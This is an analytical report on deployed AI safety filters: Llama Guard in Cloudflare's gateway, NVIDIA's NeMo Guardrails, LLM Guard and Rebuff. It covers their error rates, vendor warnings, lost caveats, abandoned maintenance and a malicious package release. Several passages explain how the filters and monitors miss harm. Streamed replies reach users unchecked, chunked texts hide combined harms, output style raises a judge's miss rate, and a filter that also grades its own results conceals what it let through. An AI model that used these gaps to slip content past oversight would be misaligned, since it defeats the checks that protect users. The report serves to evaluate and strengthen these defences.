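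Cloudflare was still using Llama Guard 3 8B eighteen months later. Its *Usage considerations*, last updated on 27 August 2026, names the model, and the release notes collected in Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes* up to 6 November mention no change. Cloudflare has added a separate model, Prompt Guard 2, to detect prompt injection (text that tries to override an AI system's instructions). Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 recommends Prompt Guard 2 for detecting prompt attacks.

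Several details in the documentation affect how much protection a customer gets:

- If the guard model doesn't respond, the gateway stops the request when the customer has set at least one category to "block". If the setting is "flag", the request goes through unchecked.
- Many chatbots stream their replies, showing the words as the model produces them. On one of Cloudflare's two interfaces, the gateway checks a streamed reply and logs the result, but the user receives the whole reply whatever the verdict. On the other, the gateway holds the reply back until it has checked all of it.
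- The gateway splits long texts into pieces and checks them separately, so it could miss a harm that only becomes clear from two pieces together.
- If a model replies with a link to an image, the gateway checks the text of the link and never looks at the image.
- Each check typically adds about half a second.

The streaming rule is the easiest to overlook. A customer could set every category to "block", see the verdicts appear in the log, and still deliver every unsafe reply in full.

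### What Cloudflare promises and what Meta claims

The launch post makes stronger claims than Meta's card for the model. In the post, Liao promises "a consistent and safe experience" whichever model the customer uses, and writes that the gateway's specialised models ensure that "only safe and appropriate information is shown to users". In the card, Meta claims only that deploying the model "will likely improve the safety of your system" and might lead to more refusals of harmless prompts. A filter with a recall of 65%, or even 93%, misses some unsafe replies, so it cannot ensure that users see only safe ones.

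Cloudflare's claim of consistency is fair in that the same filter runs in front of every provider, but the filter does not work equally well in every language. Customers can also turn on the categories for defamation, intellectual property and elections, although Meta advises sensitive users to deploy a more complex system for these. Cloudflare's post says Llama Guard helps safeguard addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details, but it lists protection against "sensitive data exposure" among the features still to come. For card numbers, a pattern rule like those Red Hat supplies would be easier to verify.

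Meta recommends deploying Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama 3.1, so it hasn't disclaimed live use altogether. But it disclaimed, or never claimed, the model's fitness for some uses, including languages beyond the eight supported ones and products with a serious defamation risk. In those uses, Llama Guard meets the first condition for a de facto safeguard, and it also meets the second for any customer who has turned the feature on.

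The third condition is doubtful. The providers behind the gateway train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a customer may have its own filters. GPT-4o mini might well have refused to explain data theft even without Cloudflare. A customer who routes traffic to an open model with little safety training has much less other protection, but no source names a customer for whom Llama Guard is the only layer against a particular harm. The case therefore gets the middle grade, "live use documented".

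Some extra layers may also not be independent. Cloudflare has built Llama Guard into Firewall for AI using the same approach as in its gateway. A customer who buys both gets two checks on each prompt, but a prompt that gets past one copy of the model is likely to get past the other.

### Catalogues and sudden replacements

Llama Guard is also available from companies that offer many models. Microsoft's catalogue includes Llama Guard 3 with Meta's model card. NVIDIA lists Llama Guard 4 as ready for commercial use, subject to licence terms, but says it neither owns nor developed the model. It asks developers to check with their own staff that the model "meets requirements for the relevant industry and use case".

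That division of labour is sensible in principle, since NVIDIA can't know what every customer is building. But to judge whether the model suits a product, a developer needs to know what Meta tested it on, which NVIDIA marks as undisclosed. The developer would have to build a test from scratch, with labelled examples from the intended product. Neither catalogue names a product that uses the model, so both show only that it is available.

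Like Perspective's users, customers who rely on a host can lose their filter when the host retires it. Groq, which runs AI models in the cloud for other companies, has retired Llama Guard models twice. Groq's *Model Deprecation* records that the company emailed users on 9 May 2025 to announce the end of Llama Guard 3, and shut it down on 6 June in favour of Llama Guard 4. On 10 February 2026, it announced the end of Llama Guard 4 with 23 days' notice. The recommended replacement, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, applies a policy that the customer writes.

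Groq advises customers to test a replacement thoroughly before the deadline. For a guard model, this means remeasuring error rates, resetting any threshold and, in the second case, writing a policy, all in about three weeks. After the shutdown, requests to the old model return errors, so an application that treats an error as "not flagged" would keep running without a filter.

### How it compares with other guard models

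In most independent tests, Llama Guard 4 raises few false alarms but misses a lot of harmful content. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared guard models on six sets of English prompts. *Exstill* (2026) used 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks, in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used six existing multilingual benchmarks and a new one of its own. Each paper also presented a guard model its team had built, so the last column below gives the best score by a model from someone else.

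| Test (F1 score) | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 | Best guard from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenGuardrails*, English prompts | 0.762 | 0.724 | 0.851 (PolyGuard-Qwen) |
| Zhao and colleagues, six multilingual benchmarks | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.77 (PolyGuard-Qwen) |
| *Exstill*, prompts in five languages other than English | not tested | 0.563 | 0.883 (Qwen3Guard 4B) |
| *Exstill*, replies in the same five languages | not tested | 0.601 | 0.825 (Qwen3Guard 4B) |

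Llama Guard 3 did better than Llama Guard 4 in both tests that included them. In Meta's in-house tests, Llama Guard 4 did better in English and about the same in other languages. Cloudflare's customers may therefore be no worse off for its decision to stay with Llama Guard 3, and deployers who upgrade shouldn't assume an improvement. Llama Guard 4 did do well on one measure of false alarms in *Exstill*, flagging 6.8% of items when the other public guards flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%.

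BabelSafe, a new benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, covers 13 language settings and takes its rules from regional AI regulations. Llama Guard 4 caught 30% of the plainly worded unsafe queries, 16% of those phrased as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, and 3% of the unsafe replies. But the replies were borderline by design, and several of Qwen's guard models also caught only 2% to 4% of them. Zhao and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard and the larger of their own two models the relevant rule with each item, while Llama Guard used its usual categories. They had also trained their own models on data from the same benchmark. The scores mainly show that a general hazard list is a poor substitute for a particular country's rules, which matters to a deployer in Turkey or Korea.

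A similar but weaker objection applies to all the tests, since every benchmark follows some policy and a deployer's policy will differ from all of them.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a benchmark of 33 systems by researchers who do not sell a guard model. They tested most of the systems on clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, with 11 categories of harm, and on replies. The leading system for prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode, caught 94.9% of the harmful ones with no false alarms. Llama Guard 4, tested on the same cases, did not reach the top group for prompts or replies. The cases were easy by design, and the researchers note that they tested no real deployment traffic, so the 94.9% figure is not a reliable guide to performance in a live product.

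Writing your own policy doesn't remove the language problem. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests of guardrails for conversations with refugees and asylum seekers. The guardrails often gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi. They also approved factual claims they had no way to check, such as claims that an aid organisation exists.

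### Using one model as both examiner and filter

In the launch post, Liao mentions that MLCommons uses Llama Guard to evaluate the safety of AI models, which reads as a recommendation. MLCommons used the original version to grade responses in its April 2024 benchmark, judging it "sufficiently accurate" but hoping to improve on it. For the 1.0 release, described in *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons developed a combined set of evaluators, and Llama Guard was among the candidates for it. So MLCommons had vetted an earlier model than the one Cloudflare uses, and had vetted it for a different job.

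Errors are less of a problem in grading than in filtering, because anyone who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. The true share of unsafe replies is (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate). In the example above, the filter flagged 11.58% of replies, and (11.58 − 11) / (69 − 11) gives the correct share, 1%, even though 94% of the flags were wrong. This correction doesn't help with filtering, because the 31 unsafe replies the filter missed have already reached users.

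If the same model filters a chatbot's replies and then grades them at the same settings, the grading can't reveal what the filter missed. Suppose the chatbot's developer blocks everything Llama Guard flags, then has Llama Guard grade the remaining 8,842 replies. It will flag none of them, because it has already passed each one. The developer could report a perfectly safe system even though 31 of those replies are unsafe.

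Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) note in *Know Thy Judge* that developers use the same kind of safety judge for benchmarks, automated attack testing and live guardrails. They found that changing the style of a model's output could raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 0.24 on the same dataset. A chatbot that writes in such a style would look safer in the benchmark and also get more harmful content past the filter. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tests the reliability of the judges themselves, using Chinese questions and answers.

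A grader from another developer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, but *TRACE* lists the same public dataset, HH-RLHF, in the training data of both ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard. Human readers are a better check but slow. They would need to read about 800 of the 8,842 replies, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 31 unsafe ones.

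## NeMo Guardrails: a toolkit deployed while its makers advised against production use

NeMo Guardrails is a free toolkit for putting rules and filters around a chatbot. NVIDIA released it in April 2023 and advised against using it in production (live service) until at least October 2025. By January 2025, NVIDIA was also naming companies that used it. The toolkit runs other filters, and Llama Guard has been one of the options since version 0.7.0. It therefore has no error rate of its own, and how much protection it provides depends on how a developer sets it up.

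### How a message passes through the rails

A developer sets up the toolkit by creating a folder of text files. The main file names the language model and lists the active checks, which NVIDIA calls rails. Other files contain any extra Python functions and the conversation rules, which are written in Colang, a small language NVIDIA designed for this purpose. The toolkit then runs between the application and the model.

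NVIDIA sorts the rails into five kinds. Suppose a customer writes to a paint shop's chatbot, "I'm Dana Reed. Can I use this paint indoors?"

1. Input rails check the message first. They can reject it, which ends the process, or alter it, for example by masking the customer's name.
2. Dialog rails work on a short standard label for the message, the "canonical form", which here might be "ask about product use". They use it to decide whether to call the model, give a fixed answer or run a function.
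3. Retrieval rails check any passages the chatbot fetches from the shop's documents, and can drop or mask a passage before the model receives it.
4. Execution rails check what goes into and comes out of any tool the chatbot uses, such as a stock lookup.
5. Output rails check the finished reply and can block or alter it.

For dialog rails, the developer writes a few sample messages for each label and a rule for what happens next. In NVIDIA's example, the label "express insult" has the sample "You are stupid", and the rule is that the bot calmly expresses willingness to help. According to a 2023 NVIDIA technical post, the toolkit either matches a rule to the label or generates one, so the developer may not have written every rule that applies.

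A rail can be a plain rule or a check by a language model. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a rail that counts the words in a message, warns the user above 80 and blocks the message above 100. The guide also includes a "self-check" rail, in which a language model checks the message against a list of company rules. Red Hat notes that this can be the same model that the rail guards. That saves running a second model, but the check is then not independent of the model it guards.

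A configuration with no rails only forwards requests to the model. A company can therefore truthfully say that it runs NeMo Guardrails while getting no protection from it, and an outsider would have to see the configuration to know. Since version 0.22.0, released in May 2026, the toolkit has sent NVIDIA anonymous counts of active rails unless the developer opts out. NVIDIA could use these counts to publish how many installations have no rails.

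Mistakes in a configuration are also easy to overlook. The sample configuration on the project's front page lists a check named "activefence moderation on input" among the output rails, apparently by mistake. The entry was there in March 2025 and was still there in May 2026.

### What NVIDIA advised, version by version

NVIDIA's publicity was more confident than its documentation from the start. In the launch post, *Right on Track*, Cohen wrote that the software included everything "businesses need to add safety" to apps that generate text. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the release on 25 April. A month later, Robust Intelligence, a competitor, pointed out in *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) that NVIDIA's documentation for version 0.1.0 ared its examples "not as out-of-the-box safety features" and strongly recommended strengthening them before production use. Robust Intelligence added that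 some press coverage had nonetheless presented the library as a way for enterprises to protect themselves.

Later versions had an explicit warning in the README, the text on a software project's front page:

| Version | Date | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | April 2023 | Strengthen the examples before production use |
| 0.5.0 (alpha) | 2023 | Production use not recommended |
| 0.9.0 (beta) | 2024 | Production use not recommended |
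| 0.12.0 (beta) | February 2025 | Production use not recommended; built-in rails are a way to get started |
| 0.17.0 (beta) | October 2025 | Same as 0.12.0 |
| README naming 0.21.0 as latest | By the end of May 2026 | No warning; built-in rails "may or may not be suitable" |

The first beta, version 0.6.0, came out around December 2023. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists its new features, including the first library of built-in rails and the first vulnerability scan of a sample bot. For version 0.5.0, NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* advised against deploying "this alpha version in a production setting". By 0.9.0, NVIDIA had replaced "alpha" with "beta" but changed little else in the warning.

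In the READMEs for versions 0.12.0 and 0.17.0, NVIDIA warned that the software was still changing in ways that could cause "instability and unexpected behavior". It also described the built-in rails as "only intended to enable you to get started quickly" and in need of further development and testing for production. More mature software would fix the instability, but a stable program can still run a filter that misses half of what it should catch.

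By the end of May 2026, NVIDIA had removed the warning about production and softened the caution about the rails. It now tells developers to work with their own team to ensure that the guardrails meet "requirements for the relevant industry and use case". NVIDIA uses almost the same words in its listing for Llama Guard 4, a model it didn't develop, so this looks like standard company wording rather than a finding about the toolkit. In the same README, NVIDIA is firmer about NVIDIA Build, its hosted trial service, which it says developers "must not" use in production.

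It is unclear in which release NVIDIA removed the warning. The README without the warning lists 0.21.0, from 12 March 2026, as the latest version, but it already describes features of 0.22.0, from 22 May. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* lists a change in 0.22.0 only as "Update README". That may be the edit that removed the warning, but NVIDIA could also have removed it in any other release after 0.17.0.

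NVIDIA published no evidence with the change. Its *Release Notes* for 0.22.0 cover new features such as streaming and usage reporting, but neither these nor the notes for the previous four releases mention leaving beta or testing whether the toolkit was ready for production. NVIDIA may have run such tests internally, but in January 2026 it was still telling developers, in its *Guardrail Catalog* for version 0.20.0, to use the sample self-check prompts only as a starting point and to evaluate further before production. By June, NVIDIA introduced the catalogue as a set of guardrails "that you can activate out of the box", while suggesting that developers combine several of them.

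NeMo Guardrails is still below version 1.0. NVIDIA says in its *Changelog* that the toolkit follows Semantic Versioning, a numbering convention that reserves versions below 1.0 for initial development. This is weak evidence of immaturity, since plenty of dependable software stays below 1.0 for years.

Developers also continue to install versions released while the warning was in place. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails*, which tracks downloads, lists about 49,000 for versions 0.11.0 and 0.14.1 combined over a recent three-month period, or roughly 3% of the total. The count includes automated test runs, so it is a poor measure of how many products use these versions. But a company that locked its version in 2025 is still running software that NVIDIA advised against deploying, regardless of any later change to the README.

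### Named users while the warning stood

In January 2025, NVIDIA announced three new guard models for the toolkit, for content safety, keeping to a topic and detecting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). It also named three companies that were using NeMo Guardrails "to safeguard AI applications":

- Amdocs, which sells software to phone and media companies, was building the toolkit into its amAIz platform.
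- Cerence AI, which makes voice assistants for cars, was using it to help filter "harmful or unpleasant requests".
- Lowe's, an American chain of home improvement stores, was using generative AI to help its staff answer customers' questions. Chandhu Nair, a senior vice president, spoke of "our recent deployments of NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails" and said that with them Lowe's ensured safe, secure and reliable responses.

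NVIDIA added that three consulting firms, TaskUs, Tech Mahindra and Wipro, were integrating the toolkit into what they offer their clients.

NVIDIA's announcement does not mention the warning and describes a framework for AI systems that companies can deploy "at scale without compromising on safety or performance". Yet a copy of the README that Ecosyste.ms collected in March 2025 still reads, "We currently do not recommend deploying this beta version in a production setting." A manager who read the announcement and an engineer who read the README could easily have reached opposite conclusions about whether the toolkit was ready for production.

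NVIDIA can reasonably argue that the free library is not its only version. At launch, Cohen wrote that NVIDIA was incorporating the toolkit into its larger NeMo framework, which enterprises could buy as a supported package. In its *Overview*, NVIDIA now recommends the library for building and testing guardrails, and a separate microservice for production. It describes the microservice as a "production-ready container image", a packaged program that a company can run across many servers. NVIDIA didn't specify in its announcement which product or version each customer had. They may have used a supported one, or written and tested their own rails, as NVIDIA asked in the README. The warning was only advice, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the library, though without warranty.

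This defence answers the caution about the software better than the one about the rails. The microservice is built on the library and reads the same configuration files. NVIDIA's comparison of the two covers how a company installs, runs and scales them, and doesn't suggest that a rail catches more harm in the microservice. If a built-in rail needed more development before production, it would still have needed that work after a company moved its configuration to the microservice. The *Overview* is also recent, so it doesn't establish what customers could buy in January 2025.

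At least one company had therefore deployed some form of the toolkit about nine months or more before NVIDIA stopped advising against production use of the library. Based on Nair's statement, Lowe's falls in the middle grade, "live use documented". The statement is a first-hand account from a named executive, but it appeared in NVIDIA's publicity and doesn't describe any other safeguards. Lowe's may well have had several. NVIDIA markets the toolkit as "an additional layer of safeguards beyond what's natively available". Neither NVIDIA nor its customers reported any resulting harm, though they would be unlikely to do so in a product announcement.

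### NVIDIA's performance figures

Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues reported only "initial results" with several providers' language models in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper that introduced the toolkit.

NVIDIA now advertises larger gains on its developer page. It reports that running up to five guardrails in parallel makes responses comply with policy 1.5 times as often (1.4 times in the headline above this result) and adds about half a second. That delay is impressively short, since Cloudflare's gateway typically adds about as much for a single check. Running the guardrails in parallel helps because the user waits only for the slowest one.

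The compliance figure is harder to use because NVIDIA doesn't give the rate without guardrails. The same factor of 1.5 could describe quite different levels of protection:

| Compliance without rails | Compliance with rails | Share of violations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 75% |

Compliance can't exceed 100%, so the rate without guardrails must have been at most 67%, which means the unprotected system broke the policy in at least a third of the test cases. That is far more than one would expect in most live products, so NVIDIA presumably chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble. NVIDIA describes the result as about 50% better protection, but the guardrails would have halved violations only if compliance started at 50%.

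NVIDIA also gives no false positive rate, which matters more as a developer adds rails. If each of five rails wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and they make their mistakes independently, the system flags 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, of harmless messages. If the rails tend to flag the same messages, the total will be lower. NVIDIA doesn't describe the test prompts, say how many there were or define compliance. Further down the same page, it advises developers to make sure they have the documentation to understand a model's "error rates, confidence intervals, and results", but its own figures don't come with that documentation.

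A deployer can fill some of the gap with the toolkit's evaluation tool, but NVIDIA says in the README that evaluating a chatbot's safety is "still an open research question".

### Red Hat's version

Red Hat includes NeMo Guardrails in OpenShift AI, its platform for running AI models. In version 3.2, from January 2026, Red Hat offered the toolkit as a Technology Preview. According to Red Hat's *Technology Preview features*, previews have no production service guarantees, and the company does not recommend using them in production. Customers who got the toolkit this way therefore had a warning from Red Hat, whether or not NVIDIA had already removed its own.

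The position in version 3.5 is less clear. Red Hat's guide describes NeMo Guardrails as part of the product, requiring no NVIDIA subscription, and introduces it without a preview notice. This suggests that Red Hat now supports the basic service in production, but it isn't an explicit commitment. One extension, which applies the rails to an AI agent's tool calls as they pass through a shared gateway, was still a preview in early releases of 3.5. Red Hat's September 2026 announcement of 3.5, published by Pipeline, promotes "integrated NeMo Guardrails that intercept malicious tool calls" as a feature, so the extension may have left preview by then.

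Red Hat names no customer that runs the toolkit through OpenShift AI, so its adoption of the toolkit shows only that the toolkit is available there. The company does give developers sensible advice on preparing a configuration. *Deploy NeMo Guardrails on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Geada, 2026) concludes a three-part tutorial in which the developer designs a configuration, tests it against large public datasets of risky prompts, and only then deploys it.

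The quickstart in Red Hat's guide is much shorter and uses only two built-in rails. One checks for names, email addresses and phone numbers, and the other checks for US Social Security numbers and words such as "password" and "secret". In Red Hat's demonstration, the quickstart blocks "My name is John Smith", and its word list would also block "I forgot my password". It works well as a demonstration, but a developer who stopped there would see the status "Ready" and have no filter against harmful requests involving violence, self-harm or weapons.

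## Why one free filter ends up as the only layer

A company can end up with a single filter without deciding that one is enough. Somebody installs a free tool early in a project, it starts returning results, and anyone who wants to add another check later has to justify the cost. Software defaults, the forms that buyers fill in, and several other factors encourage this, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

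### How common it is

There is no good figure for how many products have only one layer of protection against a serious harm. The survey of 30 AI agents by Staufer and colleagues comes closest, but they didn't count each agent's separate layers.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The most downloaded was a free filter for explicit images from a developer called Falconsai. Its popularity doesn't show what other safeguards its users have.

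Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched public code for programs that use popular Hugging Face models. They parsed the code to check that each program ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment, which left 136,375 projects. Somebody could get a better estimate by using the same method to count the projects that run exactly one guard model, but the count would miss closed commercial products, which matter most here.

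### Defaults that nobody revisits

Thomas Wang, who heads the company behind *OpenGuardrails*, describes a sensible way to introduce a filter. Each new customer starts with a week on the default sensitivity settings, with only high-risk categories such as self-harm and violence switched on. The customer's departments then adjust the thresholds based on what they learned. One customer offers AI mental health counselling to young people and needs very high sensitivity to self-harm. Another runs a complaints service and flags only the most severe insults.

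If both companies skipped the adjustment, they would run the same filter at the same settings. It would still return verdicts, so nothing would look broken. The number of deployers that skip this step is unknown.

The choice of tool can also be a default. LLM Guard is a free toolkit with 35 scanners for problems such as toxic language, leaked passwords and prompt injection. According to Ben, in *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post from the software company Grepture, it quickly became "the default answer" for developers who wanted guardrails. (Grepture sells a replacement.)

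Tutorials help keep such a default in use. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, was still using LLM Guard as its worked example in September 2026, two months after the toolkit's owner archived it. Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails* states that "No single approach is 100% effective" and recommends several layers, but the sample code readers can copy uses only one guardrail toolkit.

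### Packages that hide the model and its warnings

With LLM Guard, as with Mozilla.ai's library, a developer can add a filter by typing its name, such as "Toxicity" or "PromptInjection", without opening the underlying model's card or even knowing which model it is.

Rebuff, a free detector for prompt injection, shows how a warning can get lost as developers adopt a tool. Its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, carries a disclaimer that Rebuff is "still a prototype and cannot provide 100% protection". LangChain, a popular library for building AI applications, has a guide to using Rebuff, with a sample program that sends each message to a service hosted by Rebuff and acts on the result.

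| Hop | What the developer or user receives | What survives of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Project page (Rebuff's equivalent of a model card) | Installation steps and the disclaimer | All of it |
| Wrapper library's guide | A description of a "self-hardening prompt injection detector", with sample code | Nothing |
| Hosted service | "Injection detected: True" and scores from three checks | Nothing |
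| End product built from the sample | An error if Rebuff detects an attack, otherwise a normal answer | Nothing |

The last row describes LangChain's sample program because no public source names a product built this way. The warning disappeared without anyone having to suppress it. LangChain wrote instructions for using the tool, and the service returned data for programs, which would not use a caveat if they needed only a true or false answer.

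Sometimes a copy keeps the original text. Replicate's *nsfw image detection*, a cloud company's page for the Falconsai filter, repeats the maker's description, including its intended uses. But Falconsai's original model card, *nsfw_image_detection*, calls the model suitable for filtering explicit images "in various applications" and mentions "the highest standards of accuracy and reliability", so a faithful copy passes on more confidence than caution. Microsoft's *falconsai-nsfw-image-detection*, a catalogue entry for the same filter, gives developers the commands for sending it an image, so they can get it working without opening the original card.

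In January 2026, a downstream user, romulasry (2026), asked for help on the forum for Drupal, a program for running websites, because the Falconsai filter was returning an error. The filter was meant to stop people uploading "bad images". The user had reported the bug and emailed the maker of a YouTube video, but had received no reply to either. The email suggests that the user had followed the video to set up the filter. It isn't clear whether images were getting through in the meantime.

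Nobody has counted how many safety warnings go missing like this, but researchers have counted missing licence terms, which are easier for a computer to track. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt and colleagues found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive terms. Some AI licences forbid particular uses, such as military ones, and only 0.4% of the applications built on models with these licences kept such a licence. This is good evidence that licence terms get lost, though a developer could ignore a licence and still read the safety warnings.

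Uncertainty about a component can also be lost when others build on it. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces 232,270 chains from datasets through models to applications. In 91,067 of them (39%), an unknown licence earlier in the chain was followed by a definite one later. Similarly, a model of unknown accuracy can seem reliable when a menu lists it as "toxicity filter".

The original warning is often minimal or missing. About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, and the median card was about 238 words. Cards tended to get shorter and use more template text as developers adapted one another's models.

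Popular models are better documented, but not by much on safety. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had fields about safety. But the safety text often consisted of general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of tests or known failures. Within this group, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a model's documentation covered governance topics, so a deployer can't assume that a popular filter is well documented.

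Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way that they trained a model on another model's output. A deployer using two filters from different makers may therefore not know that the filters share an origin, as Perspective and Detoxify do.

### What a second check costs

Every check makes the user wait, so a service is unlikely to add a second filter when one alone can exceed its time limit. According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), live services typically want a filter to finish in under 50 milliseconds, while guard models with 7 to 70 billion parameters take about 200 to 600 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which presents a filter for AI agents, reports that one model balanced usefulness and speed well but that its median delay of 150 milliseconds was still too long.

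According to Ben, each of LLM Guard's model-based scanners adds a delay of 100 milliseconds to several seconds. Four scanners that take 300 milliseconds each would add 1.2 seconds if they ran one after another. Running them in parallel, as NVIDIA does with its rails, avoids most of that wait, but the company deploying them still pays for the computing power to run all four.

A second filter also adds false alarms, as extra rails do in NeMo Guardrails. *COGNIT-Guard* lists false positive rates of 7.2% to 12.4% for large guard models on XSTest, a set that includes harmless prompts with sensitive wording. Two filters with those rates would wrongly flag about 18.7% of such prompts if their mistakes were independent. The rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower, but a company whose users already complain about one filter has a reason not to install another.

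Published advice can also lead a team to stop at one filter. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) recommends simple rules for general assistants that must be fast, tools like Llama Guard for consumer products with moderate risk, and slower methods for products that face determined attackers. This is sensible advice for choosing a defence, but a product with moderate risk overall may still have one severe risk, such as a teenager asking about suicide. The filter that works best on the average message may work poorly on that teenager's message.

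### Checklists and certificates

A company can answer yes to "Does the product have a guardrail?" on a buyer's form whether its filter misses 5% of harmful content or 50%. This is a plausible reason why companies stop at one filter, but there is little evidence for it because nobody seems to have studied the guardrail questions on real purchasing and compliance forms.

Ben promotes Grepture's product partly by saying that every scan goes into an audit trail "you can hand to a compliance team". Vendors presumably advertise audit trails because customers ask for them. An audit trail can prove that a filter ran on each message, but it can't show which harmful messages the filter missed.

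Peter Albert, head of security at the software company InfluxData, recommends that companies demand the same validation from free tools such as *OpenGuardrails* as from commercial products, with an independent audit at least once a year. A form that required the miss rate from the latest audit, and an explanation of what happens when the filter is unavailable, would be much harder to satisfy with a weak filter.

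A buyer would have trouble finding a certified filter because independent assurance of AI products is only beginning. Advice about replacements therefore relies on lower standards. In *LLM Guard*, Cankurt tells teams leaving that toolkit to consider NeMo Guardrails or Guardrails AI, another free Python framework, because their developers still maintain them. Active maintenance is a reasonable minimum, but NVIDIA was advising against production use of NeMo Guardrails as late as October 2025, and an attacker published a malicious version of Guardrails AI in May 2026.

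### Whose job it is

Everyone in the supply chain can believe checking the filter is somebody else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers generally accepted that AI systems could cause harm but tended to think someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it.

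One engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework because others had written it. He expected whoever deployed his work to deal with any bias. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. A third said he was given no time in his working week to think about responsible AI. Companies often passed ethics paperwork to contractors or lower-status staff. One engineer who filled in a privacy questionnaire found questions about matters his team knew nothing about, such as how the storage was secured.

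The same reasoning fits guard models well. The researcher expects the deployer to test the filter on live traffic, while the deployer assumes the researcher has already tested it. The interviews weren't about filters, though. They show how engineers can come to think this way, but not how many do, because Widder and Nafus found participants partly through their own contacts and through other participants.

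The engineers took more responsibility when they knew their customers or feared for their reputation. One company offered its framework both as open source and as a download that required an email address. An engineer there preferred the email-gated download because it let the company contact its users. Makers of free filters usually have no list of their users, so if they discover a serious flaw, they can't tell the counselling service that relies on the filter.

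Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for a company's limited view of its supply chain. They argue that a company may know little about others even one or two steps away. They also note that cloud providers usually do little to check who their customers are or what they intend, and use standard contracts, at least for smaller clients. A small company can therefore put a hosted filter into a product without discussing the product with the host. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't draw on any survey or interviews of their own.

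Later work adds detail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user of an AI system may not learn about a risk:

- A supplier knows about the risk but keeps it confidential.
- A supplier has created the risk without noticing.
- The risk comes from combining several suppliers' products, so it appears only in use.

Better model cards could help with confidentiality, but they can't describe a risk nobody has found, so someone has to test the assembled product. Even full disclosure may not be enough. *AI Supply Chains* shows that explanations can become distorted as they pass between companies.

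*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make failures hard to trace and each company can plausibly blame another. Responsibility can also be diluted among teams and managers within a single organisation, which is one of the nine categories of causes of unaccountability in *No One to Blame* (2026). A company that trained its own filter could therefore still have nobody in charge of checking it.

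The claim that modular software spreads responsibility thinly has been influential. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (November 2026) still draws on Widder and Nafus, and on Cobbe and colleagues, for it. Interviewing the makers, packagers and deployers of the same filter would test the claim much better.

### When the maintainers leave

A filter that was a reasonable choice when it was installed can become a poor one even if the product using it doesn't change. Two tools from the security company Protect AI show how this happens.

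Protect AI acquired Rebuff in July 2023 and continued to develop it, according to Dark Reading's *Protect AI Releases 3 AI/ML Security Tools as Open Source*. The last release came out in January 2024. Ecosyste.ms lists the last code change on 7 August 2024 and 33 issues still open the following May. AppSecSanta, a site that reviews security tools, records that Protect AI archived the project on 16 May 2025, which made the code read-only. A year later, LangChain's guide still had no notice that the project was archived.

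LLM Guard followed a similar course. Its last release was in May 2025. Protect AI has since announced that Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, had acquired it. The LLM Guard project became read-only on 9 July 2026, and Protect AI says it no longer maintains the toolkit or its models. But Cankurt notes that the package still installs normally.

Rebuff was archived 16 months after its last release, and LLM Guard 14 months after its own. A deployer who waited for an official notice would have spent those months running an ageing filter. A filter that stays the same gradually misses more, because attackers invent new kinds of prompt injection and companies introduce new formats for passwords and access keys.

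Volunteers can take over a tool's maintenance. LLM Guard Rails' *llm-guardrails-maintained* continues LLM Guard and fixes several security holes. But it is a separate package with a different name, so a product that installs the original doesn't get the fixes unless somebody learns about the new version and switches.

### When the package is the attack

A guardrail can put a product at risk. On 11 May 2026, at about 6 pm Pacific time, an attacker published a malicious version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI on PyPI. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758*, the US government's record of the incident, security researchers spotted it within about two hours, and PyPI then quarantined the package.

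The security company Gurucul, citing the project's advisory, traces the attack to an employee's stolen access token for GitHub, which hosts the code. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs across the project's repositories. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) links the release to a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud, which steals credentials and spreads to every package it can reach with them.

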